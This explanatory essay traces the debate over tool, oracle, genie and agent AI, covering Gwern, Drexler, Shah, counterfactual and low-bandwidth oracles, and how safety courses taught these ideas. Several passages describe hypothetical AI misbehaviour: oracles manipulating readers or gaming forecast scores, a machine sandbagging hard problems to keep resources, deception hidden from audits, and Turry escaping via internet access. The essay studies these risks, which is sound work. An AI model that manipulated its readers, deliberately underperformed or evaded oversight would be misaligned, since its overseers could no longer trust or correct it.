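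The better a tool AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person who checks its plans. Suppose the mayor's traffic program takes 50 minutes to produce a plan and an engineer takes 10 minutes to check it. If a new version of the program is 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 10.5, and the engineer's check takes up 95% of that time. Further improvements to the program's speed can save at most 30 seconds, while removing the engineer makes the whole process 21 times faster.

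Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where software buys and sells within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay, improving the software can at most double the speed. People can also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later the humans mostly picked from moves the program suggested. Gwern says that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

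He also cites YouTube, whose recommendation software used to predict which video a person would watch next. Engineers replaced this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward, so that the software would take account of the later effects of each recommendation. In 2019 the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". This is good evidence that agents can be worth more to a company, but the gain came from influencing viewers, which people who prefer tools are trying to avoid.

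Gwern even doubted that Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example, is a tool. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic it measures next. He also assumed, without offering evidence, that Google constantly experiments on users to increase usage and advertising revenue. If he is right, Google Maps answers each driver like a tool but is part of a business that works like an agent.

### Choosing what to learn from

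Gwern's second argument was that agents would also be better at the tool's own job of finding correct answers, because a program learns faster if it can choose its data.

Suppose a program has to find, to within 0.1 km/h, the speed between 0 and 100 km/h at which cars start to skid on a certain bend. If it learns from tests at random speeds, it needs roughly 1,000 of them before some are likely to fall close enough to the limit. If it chooses the speeds, it can test 50, then 25 or 75, and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are enough, because they divide the range by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Halving the error again takes about twice as many random tests, but only one more chosen test.

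Gwern found choices of this kind at every level of a neural network, the type of program behind most recent AI. A network can choose which part of an image to focus on, how long to compute before answering, and which examples to train on. Software can also choose the network's design. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which led it to positions that weren't in its data from human games.

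He also gave what he called a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. He acknowledged that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act.

Most of these examples depend on a very broad meaning of "action". A network that chooses which part of a photograph to examine has no preference about anything outside the photograph. The examples show that software improves when it controls its own data and computation, but not that it also needs a lasting goal about the world. The skidding test comes closer to acting in the world, since somebody has to drive a car round the bend at each speed the program picks.

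*Tools want to become agents*, a short post, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan within the owner's resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. The program's top recommendation to the mayor could be to put it in charge of the signals, even if it had no desire for power.

Neither argument counts the cost of accidents. A comment in *AI safety without goal directed behavior* noted that a system that might cause a catastrophe is less economically efficient, although people might still build it because they underestimate the risk or are in a race. A company might also choose such a system because it wouldn't pay the full cost of an accident. Suppose an agent earns a company $10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that costs $2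 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so society is better off with the tool. If the company can lose only $200 million before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $2 million a year, so it still makes more money with the agent.

### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the Oxford researcher Drexler (2019) argued that people would give up little by doing without a general agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

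Drexler's main example was machine translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another and stops. Superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology might help it, but if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. He concluded that a system can know a great deal about the world without making plans for it.

Drexler also responded to those who expected AI to become powerful by rewriting its own code. He argued that AI research consists of tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design and testing the result, which developers can automate one at a time. The technology then improves faster and faster without any single program improving itself. The collection of services would include one for developing new services, and some of its products would be agents built for particular jobs. Drexler thought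 this would provide everything people hoped to get from a self-improving general agent and be easier to build, so few would have a reason to build the agent.

Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that special-purpose software could not replace general intelligence, because the economy has too many tasks and some would change before programmers had covered them all. Drexler's service for developing services answers most of this objection, because nobody has to write every program in advance.

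The main reply to Drexler is that some work is hard to divide. When somebody runs a company for ten years, decisions about staff, prices and products depend on one another, so a person or a program has to keep an overall plan and revise it. If a person does this, they may slow the work down, as Gwern argued. If software does it, the collection of programs starts to resemble an agent, even though each one has a limited task. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding such emergent behaviour as a subject for further study.

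He also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. Amdahl's law supports this argument for slow-moving work. If a factory takes two years to build, a week spent reviewing the plan adds only about 1% to the total time, while in trading a human reviewer may account for half the delay. The pressure to remove people therefore varies greatly between kinds of work, and Gwern's examples come mostly from fast-moving work.

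Drexler acknowledged that AI services could help bad actors, make products more addictive, and make dangerous agents easier to build. He considered what people might do with AI systems a harder problem than what the systems might choose to do. Karnofsky had told Tallinn much the same in 2011.

### Does intelligence imply goals?

Some researchers thought that market incentives hardly mattered, because any sufficiently intelligent system would have goals anyway. They relied on *coherence arguments*, which start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. For example, a commuter might prefer the bus to the tram, the bicycle to the bus and the tram to the bicycle, and be willing to pay a dollar for each switch to an option she prefers. If she starts with a tram ticket, she will pay to switch to the bus, then to the bicycle, then back to the tram, losing three dollars in the process.

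Theorems show that an agent whose preferences avoid such traps can be described as maximising expected utility. The argument went that an advanced AI system would presumably avoid them, so it would maximise a utility function, and would seek resources and protect itself as Bostrom feared.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected the last step in 2018. He pointed out that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function, and gave a recipe for constructing one. For every history *h* and action *a*:

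U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A robot that only twitches maximises its utility under this rule, but it has no reason to acquire computers or to stop anyone from switching it off. You therefore can't tell whether a system is dangerous from knowing that it maximises *some* utility function.

Critics mostly accepted Shah's logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called the argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that the need for coherence pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour without guaranteeing it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, published the following month, agreed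 with Shah that coherence does not rule out any behaviour.

The push is easy to see in software that already serves some outcome. Suppose the city's signal program spends $10,000 to save an hour of travel in one district but doesn't spend $5,000 to save an hour in another. Engineers can save more hours with the same money by moving it to the second district, which brings the program closer to maximising hours saved. They would find nothing to correct in the twitching robot. So the force that Grace described depends on whether people build systems to achieve outcomes, and that depends on their incentives.

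In his next essay, Shah wrote that he expected people to want goal-directed systems, because people have goals themselves and because pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for software to find methods that no human has thought of. But he thought it was worth looking for other designs with similar abilities. One would carry out an instruction each day and plan only for that day, though he doubted that this would be safe in a very powerful system. Another would learn how people reason and then reason that way for much longer than a person could.

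He also separated having goals from taking actions, which the words "tool" and "agent" tend to combine. A program that imitates a person takes actions but need not have a goal of its own. Commenters objected that to imitate a goal-directed person in an unfamiliar situation, the program would have to do the same planning as the person. One answer was that an imitator becomes a more exact copy as it improves, whereas a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own aims. This limits how far the imitator's planning can go, but it doesn't show that the imitator does no planning.

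*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), written a year before Ngo's course curriculum, divides agency into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The last column gives examples of these traits for the mayor's traffic adviser.

| Trait | Meaning | An adviser that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it | Forecasts traffic as if no driver will read the forecast |
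| Planning | It considers many possible sequences of actions | Scores one road change at a time |
| Consequentialism | It chooses plans for their outcomes | Suggests what a typical engineer would suggest |
| Scale | It cares about distant and long-term effects | Counts only this week's delays |
| Coherence | All its parts work towards one plan | Its signal and roadworks modules undo each other's changes |
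| Flexibility | It adapts its plan when circumstances change | Keeps the same plan after a bridge closes |

The list can be used to ask which traits a job requires. Designing a city's roads takes a lot of planning and some flexibility, but perhaps very little concern for the distant future. A system that lacks these traits could still become powerful, however. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes AI systems that seek power as a means to something else, those that seek it for its own sake, and those that gain it without aiming for it, for example because people hand it to them. An AI adviser with no goals could end up running the city's roads because officials stopped questioning its advice.

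In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined the incentives to build highly capable systems that make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such systems would be useful, and training one general planner might be cheaper than building many narrow programs. He also thought that planning might emerge as a by-product of training on difficult tasks, in which case a developer who set out to build a tool could get an agent instead. Carlsmith judged it about 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build such systems, assuming they become feasible by 2070. That leaves a real chance that less agentic systems would be enough.

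### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Yudkowsky's objection about the despairing patient rested on a strange and cruel case. Self-confirming predictions also arise in ordinary forecasting. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run, in which depositors rush to take out their money, if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast frightens some depositors into withdrawing. If the forecaster announces probability *p*, then:

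true probability of a run = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

An announced probability is accurate only if it equals the probability that results from announcing it. Solving *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p* gives *p* = 0.5, the only accurate figure. A forecast of 10% would be inaccurate because publishing it raises the risk to 18%.

A forecaster could arrive at 50% without intending to influence people. Suppose it publishes a 10% risk of a run for many similar banks and finds that 18% of them suffer runs. It corrects its forecast to 18%, and the rate rises to 24.4%. Each correction looks like an honest improvement, but the forecasts gradually move towards 50%, where the risk is five times what it would have been if the forecaster had published nothing.

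A system that chooses its announcements to get the best score may do something worse. A common scoring method penalises a forecaster by (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and by *p*² if it does not. With these depositors, the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*).

| Announced probability | True probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
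| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The accurate announcement has the highest possible penalty because a run with a 50% chance is as hard to predict as a coin toss. The system scores best by announcing that a run is either certain or impossible, and the scoring method gives it no reason to prefer the harmless announcement. Gwern's list of problems with oracles includes the danger that an oracle can make questions about the world easier to answer by changing the world.

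### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. The method has four steps:

1. The oracle writes an answer.
2. A random device that the oracle cannot influence decides whether to hide the answer.
3. If the device hides it, nobody reads it, and the operators later score it against what happened.
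4. If the device shows it, people can use it, but the oracle receives no score.

Only hidden answers are scored, so the oracle can't improve its score by affecting its readers. In the bank example it minimises 0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.1. It writes its answer before the device selects whether to hide it, so it answers 10% every time, even if the device hides only one answer in a hundred.

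When the forecast is a warning, readers often want to know what would happen if nobody saw it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) noted that a good forecast of a danger should prompt people to prevent it. If a council learns that a bridge will collapse unless somebody acts, it can repair the bridge. The same paper described a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning, so the operators need not withhold real answers.

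The design removes one motive for manipulation, but it has limits. After the oracle publishes its 10% estimate, the true risk is 18%, so the depositors have a figure that is too low. The oracle also cannot predict much about events that depend on its own advice, such as how traffic will change once the city adopts the plan in its report. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they can score only one question in a hundred, and they cannot score a forecast about 2040 until 2040. The incentive works only if the oracle's sole goal is a good score on the current question. An oracle with longer-term aims could still manipulate people through the answers they read.

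Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can transmit only a little information. If it picks from eight prepared answers, it conveys just three bits, too few for a persuasive speech. But the single word "run" could still start a run on the bank, so the operators have to make sure that every prepared answer is safe to read.

Advice needs a different remedy, and Drexler proposed one. Suppose a road plan would save ten lives if the council adopted it. The council has a 30% chance of adopting it after a plain report and a 90% chance after an alarming one. If the developers give the adviser one point for each life actually saved, its expected score is three for the plain report and nine for the alarming one. If they score it on how well it estimates what would happen *if* the council adopted each plan, the alarming report scores no higher. The adviser can then list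 options with their costs, benefits and risks, and its score doesn't depend on which one the council picks.

This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's claim that any formal rule for explaining a plan would reward manipulation. But the answer depends on developers choosing the second way of scoring. Drexler conceded that competition might favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". A company that sells advice may earn more from the system that customers find most convincing.

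### What had people agreed on by 2021?

By then, most participants accepted that the coherence theorems do not by themselves prove that an intelligent machine will pursue goals. They also expected demand for agents in at least some kinds of work, and Drexler's own model included agents as products. Few disputed that rewarding an oracle for the accuracy of answers people read can give it an incentive to influence those people, or that a counterfactual oracle avoids this problem for suitable questions if the design's assumptions hold.

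Gwern and Drexler still disagreed about how much a society would lose by avoiding general agents. Gwern expected a large loss that would grow as the technology advanced, while Drexler thought AI services could supply nearly all the benefits. No one had shown whether a system powerful enough to plan a city or run a research programme would develop goals its makers had not intended, as Bostrom and Carlsmith feared.

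People also disagreed about whether systems without broad goals could protect the world from someone else's agent. Drexler thought that AI security services could safely constrain even superintelligent agents. A critic of Shah's essays argued that a reliable defence would need long and sophisticated plans for acting in the physical world, and that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.

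## How were the types taught before 2021?

A newcomer to AI safety in these years could learn about the four types from a reading group, a popular blog or an online encyclopedia without reading the original exchanges. According to a common story, such introductions taught the case against tool AI as settled. If so, they would have presented the proposal only alongside its rebuttal, never assigned the original, and never asked learners to defend it. Physics courses treat perpetual motion this way, describing the machines only to explain why they fail.

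Teachers can also close a question without arguing about it, by leaving the proposal out or by choosing definitions that give it no place.

### The *Superintelligence* reading group

The fullest treatment came from the weekly online group that Grace ran on LessWrong for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had been a party to the 2012 dispute. The announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*, welcomed both newcomers and people who already knew the book. From 15 September 2014, members read about half a chapter a week, and each Monday Grace posted a summary, notes and questions to discuss in the comments. Her 29 weekly topics included oracles, genies and sovereigns, starting on 22 December, and tool AIs, starting on 29 December.

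In both weeks Grace included a section called "Another view". For the oracle week she chose a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky argued that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, and she warned in *Superintelligence 15* that she did not know how closely it matched his current opinion. For the tool week she chose a long extract from Karnofsky's post, including the Google Maps example and the two sets of instructions that separate a tool from an agent. Bostrom is fairly favourable to oracles and sceptical of tools, so both writers disagreed with him. The assigned reading was only Bostrom's, but Grace's notes included the core of Karnofsky's proposal in his own words.

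Grace also strengthened his case. Critics feared that a powerful tool would choose its words to manipulate the user. Grace replied that manipulative wording would help a tool that searches for the most effective message, but not one that searches for the plan that would work best if the mayor carried it out. Drexler's later remedy for biased advice uses similar reasoning. Grace added that the mayor might still overlook some perverse way in which the plan achieves its result, but at least the program would not have designed the plan to hide it.

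Grace also questioned Bostrom's main argument, which assumed that a powerful tool would be a search process. She thought this was closer to a definition of intelligence than to a finding about machines. Her counterexample was a tool that takes a user's plan and describes its major consequences. The output has to be accurate, but it is not selected for its effect on the world, and the program might produce it by transforming the data in a fixed way, without comparing alternatives. However, she also noted the pressure to replace slow human decision-makers with agents.

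Her open questions included whether a goal-directed oracle would be easier to make than one without goals, and whether people could make powerful tools without incidentally creating powerful forces for pursuing particular goals. One research project she suggested was to find out how often an attempt to build one type would produce another. She also asked which types would win if people developed them side by side.

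### What the members doubted

Some members could not see why the problem was hard. One wrote that current software seems docile, since programmers struggle to get it to do anything and rarely worry that it will do something unrelated. He or she asked why AGI should be the opposite. Another asked what problem would remain if a tool's only goal were to answer questions correctly. A third doubted that a machine could scheme in secret, because its owner would have strong financial reasons to account for its computations, but a programmer replied that he could not even work out why his e-book reader froze.

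Transparency came up again in the week on tool AI. One member used constraint solvers, programs that search for a solution satisfying a list of conditions, and trusted them because he could pause one halfway and predict its next steps exactly. He thought only a search too opaque for this, such as one using neural networks, could produce a hidden agent. His argument is a good defence of constraint solvers, but it doesn't reassure anyone who expects AGI to come from neural networks.

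A second member had found the idea of AI without goals "very enticing" until the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano persuaded him that a programmer might try to write such a program and fail. Ordinary software does not have this kind of bug. But gradient descent trains a network through many small automatic adjustments, so the programmer does not write the resulting procedure and may not know what it is.

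Another comment extended Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. Suppose a future version sends drivers along different routes to reduce congestion and adjusts its recommendations according to the results. If nobody remembers to count unfinished journeys, it may learn to favour a road with many accidents, because a driver who crashes never records a late arrival. Each driver can still refuse the suggested route.

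Defenders of tool AI proposed their own safeguards. One suggested giving the machine a fixed amount of energy to find a solution, after which it must halt, so that it would not have enough to work out how to trick anyone. A critic answered that the machine could solve the easy problems, pretend to fail at the hard ones, and use the surplus when its owners gave it more energy. The defender replied with an audit in which the machine would have to hand over a randomly chosen part of the record of its computations, without knowing in advance which part. He admitted that nobody knew whether people could still spot deception in such a record once the tasks became very complex, and said MIRI should be researching this.

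Another commenter considered a tool to be a system that does nothing by default, and thought this made it safer in the way a guard rail makes a road safer. He attributed the whole dispute to people at MIRI repeatedly misunderstanding this claim, because they saw safety as all or nothing and wanted mathematical proof of it. That fits the 2012 exchange rather well, since Karnofsky claimed only that tools were much less dangerous, while Yudkowsky kept asking for a formal account.

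Some doubts counted against the more restricted types. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer, worried about who would be asking the oracle questions, since ambitious and aggressive men often end up in charge of large projects and an obedient machine would obey a dictator as it would anyone else. He thought this was a reason to give the system some independence, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

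The reading group is therefore an exception to the common account. Its members could read the proposal in its author's words, their host argued partly in its favour, and several of them defended it. Nobody declared the question settled.

### Wait But Why

Tim Urban brought the types to the general public in January 2015, in the second part of a two-part series on his blog Wait But Why (2015). The first part already had 22,000 shares on social media when the second came out. In June, Guan (2015) recommended the series as "a perfect primer for the layperson" in a notice for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also titled *Wait But Why*.

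Urban explained three of Bostrom's types with examples from transport. An oracle explains how to manufacture a more efficient car engine, a genie builds one, and a sovereign tries to invent a faster, cheaper and safer way to travel than the car. Urban called Google a primitive oracle. His list omits tools and appears in the cheerful part of the post, just before he goes through Kurzweil's predictions. He raises no objection there to any of the three types.

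The frightening part is about Turry, a fictional machine with a robotic arm that practises writing a marketing note. When its engineers ask what would help it improve, it requests samples of casual English. They connect it to the internet for an hour to collect some, and a month later it kills everyone on Earth. Turry's request is an answer chosen for its effect on the people who asked, which is the danger critics saw in oracles, although Turry is not an oracle itself. Urban uses the story to explain instrumental goals and does not compare Turry to an oracle. He also dismisses boxing because he thinks a superintelligence could persuade people as easily as an adult persuades a four-year-old.

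In explaining what motivates an AI system, Urban writes that a GPS has the goal of giving efficient directions and Watson has the goal of answering questions accurately. Karnofsky had used a route planner and Watson as examples of software with no such drive. Urban presents one side's premise as a fact about computers and doesn't mention that anyone had disputed it. This doesn't count as teaching an objection as settled, because the blog contains no tool proposal at that point. Still, its readers had less reason to take tool AI seriously than the members of Grace's group, who had at least seen the argument.

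### Alice and Bob on Arbital

Arbital was an online encyclopedia of the mid-2010s where Yudkowsky and others explained problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Its pages on the types are undated. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is the closest match to the common story. It is an unfinished dialogue in which Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions and Bob criticizes the proposal in detail.

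Bob first argues that the system's safety depends on how well its makers can give it a stable goal of doing nothing except answering questions. Alice responds with stronger and stronger confinement, putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for the answers, and then inside three layers of simulation. The rest exists only as notes. Bob objects that the machine could manipulate the person reading its answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits and asks which of two policies would be better for the world. Bob replies that a hostile system could use even that choice to steer the future towards another hostile AI.

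Alice's last design is the provability oracle of the title. People choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the oracle tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The proof goes to a simple checking program, which prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof, so it cannot persuade anyone. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless, because knowing that a theorem is provable does not save the world. If Alice lets the machine suggest theorems about AI design, it becomes useful again, but it also regains many ways to influence what people build.

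Bob's reasoning about usefulness is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a genie has a 30% chance of working safely and, if it does, an 80% chance of protecting the world from other people's AI, for a 24% chance of success overall. If an oracle has a 60% chance of working safely but its answers then have only a 20% chance of protecting anyone, its overall chance is 12%. If the answers had a 50% chance, the total would be 30%, and the oracle would be the better choice. Bob gives no such estimates, apart from a deliberately extreme example in which the oracle is 0.01% safer. He also counts almost nothing as useful except preventing catastrophe. When Alice points out that her machine could advance mathematics more than people could in two hundred years, he answers that MIRI's own field would gain a week or a month.

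This page meets every part of the test. An invented character, whose role is to be corrected, makes the proposal. The page doesn't refer readers to any real advocate, and its closing list of lessons explains why restricted AI so often looks safer than it is. However, the page criticizes an oracle with goals of its own and doesn't mention Karnofsky's claim that a program might have no goals.

### A vocabulary of agents

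That claim had no obvious place elsewhere on the site either. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* lists "advanced agent types", with entries for autonomous AGI, task-directed AGI, oracles, and non-self-improving agents whose algorithms people understand. The last entry resembles Yudkowsky's name for Karnofsky's proposal, a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", except that it is now explicitly an agent. There is no entry for tools. Arbital's *Oracle* classes oracles as a kind of genie, which leaves out the goal-free question-answerer that Grace had counted as a kind of tool. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise starts from the question of how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given. A student who learned the subject in these terms could easily miss that anyone had proposed building AI that is not an agent.

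Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* treats genies much more favorably. It renames them task-directed AGIs and lists several advantages over sovereigns. A task-directed system can ask its user questions before and during the work. It needs only enough power for the job, and describing a safe way to cure cancer may be simpler than describing everything people value. This reduces the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that the people who give the orders face continuing temptation, whereas the makers of a sovereign face it mainly while they are building the system.

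The LessWrong page's edit history shows that the definition changed along with the name. In one version, a genie relies on people to work out which short-term steps will lead to good long-term results. In the later wording, the order itself must be one that a limited amount of effort can complete. Painting one car pink qualifies because the job can be finished, but the mayor's command to reduce traffic deaths does not, since there is always more to do. The new definition therefore excludes the open-ended commands that made Bostrom's genies hard to tell from sovereigns. The new name may also have appealed to people who disliked the word "genie". One LessWrong commenter called Bostrom's distinction really useful but admitted to avoiding it because the word sounded unprofessional.

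Yudkowsky recommended studying sovereigns first, listing every problem they raise, and only then checking which of those problems become easier for a task-directed system. He feared that people who started with the easier design would strike problems off the list too early. This order is sensible for a researcher who wants a complete list, but a beginner who follows it spends a long time on the most dangerous design before asking whether anyone needs to build it.

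The comments under the page are much less settled than the dialogue. Christiano argued that a genie that consults a person about every important decision would quickly become impractical. If each decision needs advice from three other AI systems, and a person has to direct each of those in the same way, there are 81 decisions to make four layers down. He proposed a "pseudo-genie" that consults the person only occasionally and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would say. He claimed that it could fail catastrophically only if the prediction was wrong or the original genie would have failed too. He expected wrong predictions to be mostly harmless, since even a crude model of a person would predict that the person does not want to die.

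Christiano's opponent thought it far easier to build a cautious genie that makes a burrito with few side effects than a machine that can predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a genie. He also suspected that Christiano was assuming a solution to the main problem, because a useful system that kills people only through prediction errors would already be most of what alignment researchers wanted. In this exchange, which was far down the page, the two specialists could not agree on what they disagreed about.

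### Wiki entries

The short reference entries contain hardly any argument. Pablo and Leo (2021) began writing and editing the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum wiki's entry on tool AI on 26 January 2021, just after the period covered here. The entry says that people claim tools pose fewer risks than agents and propose them as a possible "solution (or dissolution)" of the alignment problem, and it gives no rebuttal. It recommends Bostrom's five sceptical pages on tools but not Karnofsky's post, so a reader who followed the reference would find the objection to tool AI without the original defence. Pablo's companion entry, *Oracle AI*, also describes a proposed solution, and recommends Muehlhauser's 2012 taxonomy alongside Bostrom.

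In a LessWrong entry, pedrochaves and colleagues describe oracle AI as a regularly proposed solution whose safety people have long debated. The entry was still changing in December 2024, so it is weak evidence of what learners read before 2021.

| Source | Year | Types that appear | Is the original proposal assigned? | How the objection appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence 15* | 2014 | Oracle, genie, sovereign | No, but Grace points to the 2012 Oxford paper on oracles | As "another view", with open questions |
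| Tool week of the *Superintelligence reading group* | 2014 | Tool | No, but the notes include a long extract | In Bostrom's chapter, with arguments on both sides in the notes |
| Wait But Why | 2015 | Oracle, genie, sovereign | No | None to the types; boxing dismissed |
| Arbital, provability oracle | Undated | Oracle, genie | No | As a step-by-step rebuttal |
| Arbital, task-directed AGI | Undated | Genie under a new name, sovereign, oracle | No | As a list of problems, with a dispute in the comments |
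| EA Forum, tool AI | 2021 | Tool | No, only Bostrom's pages | Only in the suggested reading |
| pedrochaves and colleagues | Edited until 2024 | Oracle | No, but the 2012 Oxford paper is a reference | As a long-running debate |

The table contains no university courses, where assigned readings and set questions matter most. Berkeley's teaching between 2016 and 2020 has not been checked, nor have MIRI's FAQ and study guides, the safety syllabus of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) or the question-and-answer site aisafety.info. A lecturer who assigned Yudkowsky's reply without Karnofsky's post would be better evidence for the common story than an unfinished dialogue on Arbital.

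## When did the types leave the main courses, and why?

Bostrom's four types disappeared at some point between December 2014, when Grace's group spent two weeks on them, and the start of AGI Safety Fundamentals in Cambridge. They are absent from that course's surviving early reading lists. Between 2021 and late 2022, the course later dropped the wider question of whether a very capable AI system would have goals at all.

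### Three versions of one course

Effective Altruism Cambridge started the course for beginners because people who came to a local reading group on technical papers kept finding that they couldn't follow it. The closest thing to the earliest syllabus is the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation that credits the Cambridge group. It links to a February 2021 podcast episode, so it can't be older than that.

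The required readings for the list's second week are Shah's essay "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence, and an introduction to the idea that training can produce a program with aims of its own. The optional readings include Gwern's essay against tool AI, Shah's essay on coherence arguments, half of the chapter on goals and agency from *AGI safety from first principles*, and a summary of Drexler's report. Together, the readings cover most of the published argument on both sides, and the required ones alone include an essay on whether people would build agents.

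Whoever adapted the list could have moved readings between the two categories. But a comment on the next version confirms that Shah's essay had been required.

Ngo published that version in late 2021 for a cohort starting in January 2022. About 150 people had taken part in the previous round. A former participant noticed that Shah's essay had become optional and objected that every required reading for the week now assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant hadn't found the essay very convincing and didn't mind the change in itself.

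Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question, but he was not fully happy with any of the posts on it. He first thought that his own *AGI safety from first principles* came closest to what he wanted, then decided that Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI covered the question better, and added the report's chapters on timelines and incentives to the core readings.

About a year later, the question was again missing from the core readings. The late 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* lists Carlsmith as a further reading and no longer includes Gwern, Drexler or Shah's two essays.

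| Reading | *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, 2021 or later | Late 2021 | Ngo, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, "Will humans build goal-directed agents?" | Required | Optional | Absent |
| Gwern on tool AI | Optional | Not in the core | Absent |
| Summary of Drexler's report | Optional | Not in the core | Absent |
| Carlsmith on incentives to build agents | Absent | Core | Further reading |
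| Bostrom on instrumental convergence | Required, as a paper | Core, as chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* | Core, as chapter 7 |
| Bostrom on the four types (chapter 10) | Absent | Not in the core | Absent |

The outline Ngo published in late 2021 lists only the core readings, so Gwern and Drexler may still have been optional readings then. They were certainly gone a year later.

Shah does appear in the late-2022 list, with a paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with a correct reward still learns the wrong goal. Suppose the mayor's engineers reward a program for reducing traffic deaths, and during training deaths fall only when traffic slows down. The program may learn to slow traffic, and keep doing so on a road where slow lorries cause the crashes. This is a real problem, but it arises only if the program has learned a goal, and Shah's earlier essay was about whether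 it needed to have one.

### What one participant had assumed

The same former participant said that before the course they had never considered that AGI might not be goal-directed. AI systems have an objective function, the formula that scores their outputs in training, so it seemed to follow that a superintelligence would try to reshape the world to suit its formula. The participant thought that popular introductions, including Wait But Why and Yudkowsky's writing, rested on the same assumption. They learned from the chapter on goals and agency, which they read during the first round of the course, that AGI doesn't logically have to be goal-directed.

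One person's recollection is thin evidence. Still, it matches Urban's remark about the goal of a GPS.

The inference fails because engineers apply the objective function to a program from outside. Say they train a network to forecast next month's crashes. They compare each forecast with the true number and adjust the network to reduce the error. This makes the forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't follow that the network wants accuracy, or would prefer a month in which crashes were easy to predict. Training might produce a network with such a preference, but you can't tell from the objective function whether it has.

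The late-2022 course taught part of this. Ngo explains in his notes that the reward function changes a system's behaviour during training, but that the system doesn't use it while carrying out a task. He concludes that the system's motives may differ from the reward. A reader could also conclude that the system may have no motives of that kind, but none of that week's core readings discusses this possibility.

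All three versions use the same framing: they introduce the second week as covering how and why AGIs might develop goals misaligned with those of humans. In the early list, Shah's essay made participants examine the premise. Once the essay was gone, the premise came up only if someone raised it in discussion.

### Questions without readings

Some of the discussion prompts do raise the issue. One asks when it is useful to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning and how that goal differs from a human one, then asks the same about companies and countries. Describing a chess program this way helps predict the result of a game, since you can expect a strong program to beat you even if you don't know which moves it will play. It doesn't help predict what the program will do about a power cut, because an ordinary chess program has no representation of the computer it runs on.

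Another prompt is whether a "myopic" AGI, whose goals cover only a short period, would still have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. This resembles the design Shah had suggested, which plans only for the current day. If the mayor's signal program aims only to reduce today's delays, it gains nothing from ordering computers that arrive next week. But it could do less about today's delays if an engineer switched it off at nine in the morning, and it could use any spare computers on the city's network immediately. A short horizon therefore removes only some of the dangerous incentives, and how much it helps depends on what the program could do in a day.

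In the fifth week participants study debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges them. Ngo points out that the method only trains systems to answer questions correctly, and asks how much this matters for making economically competitive agents. Gwern had asked the same question about oracles, but his text and Drexler's, which examined it most thoroughly, were no longer on the reading list by then.

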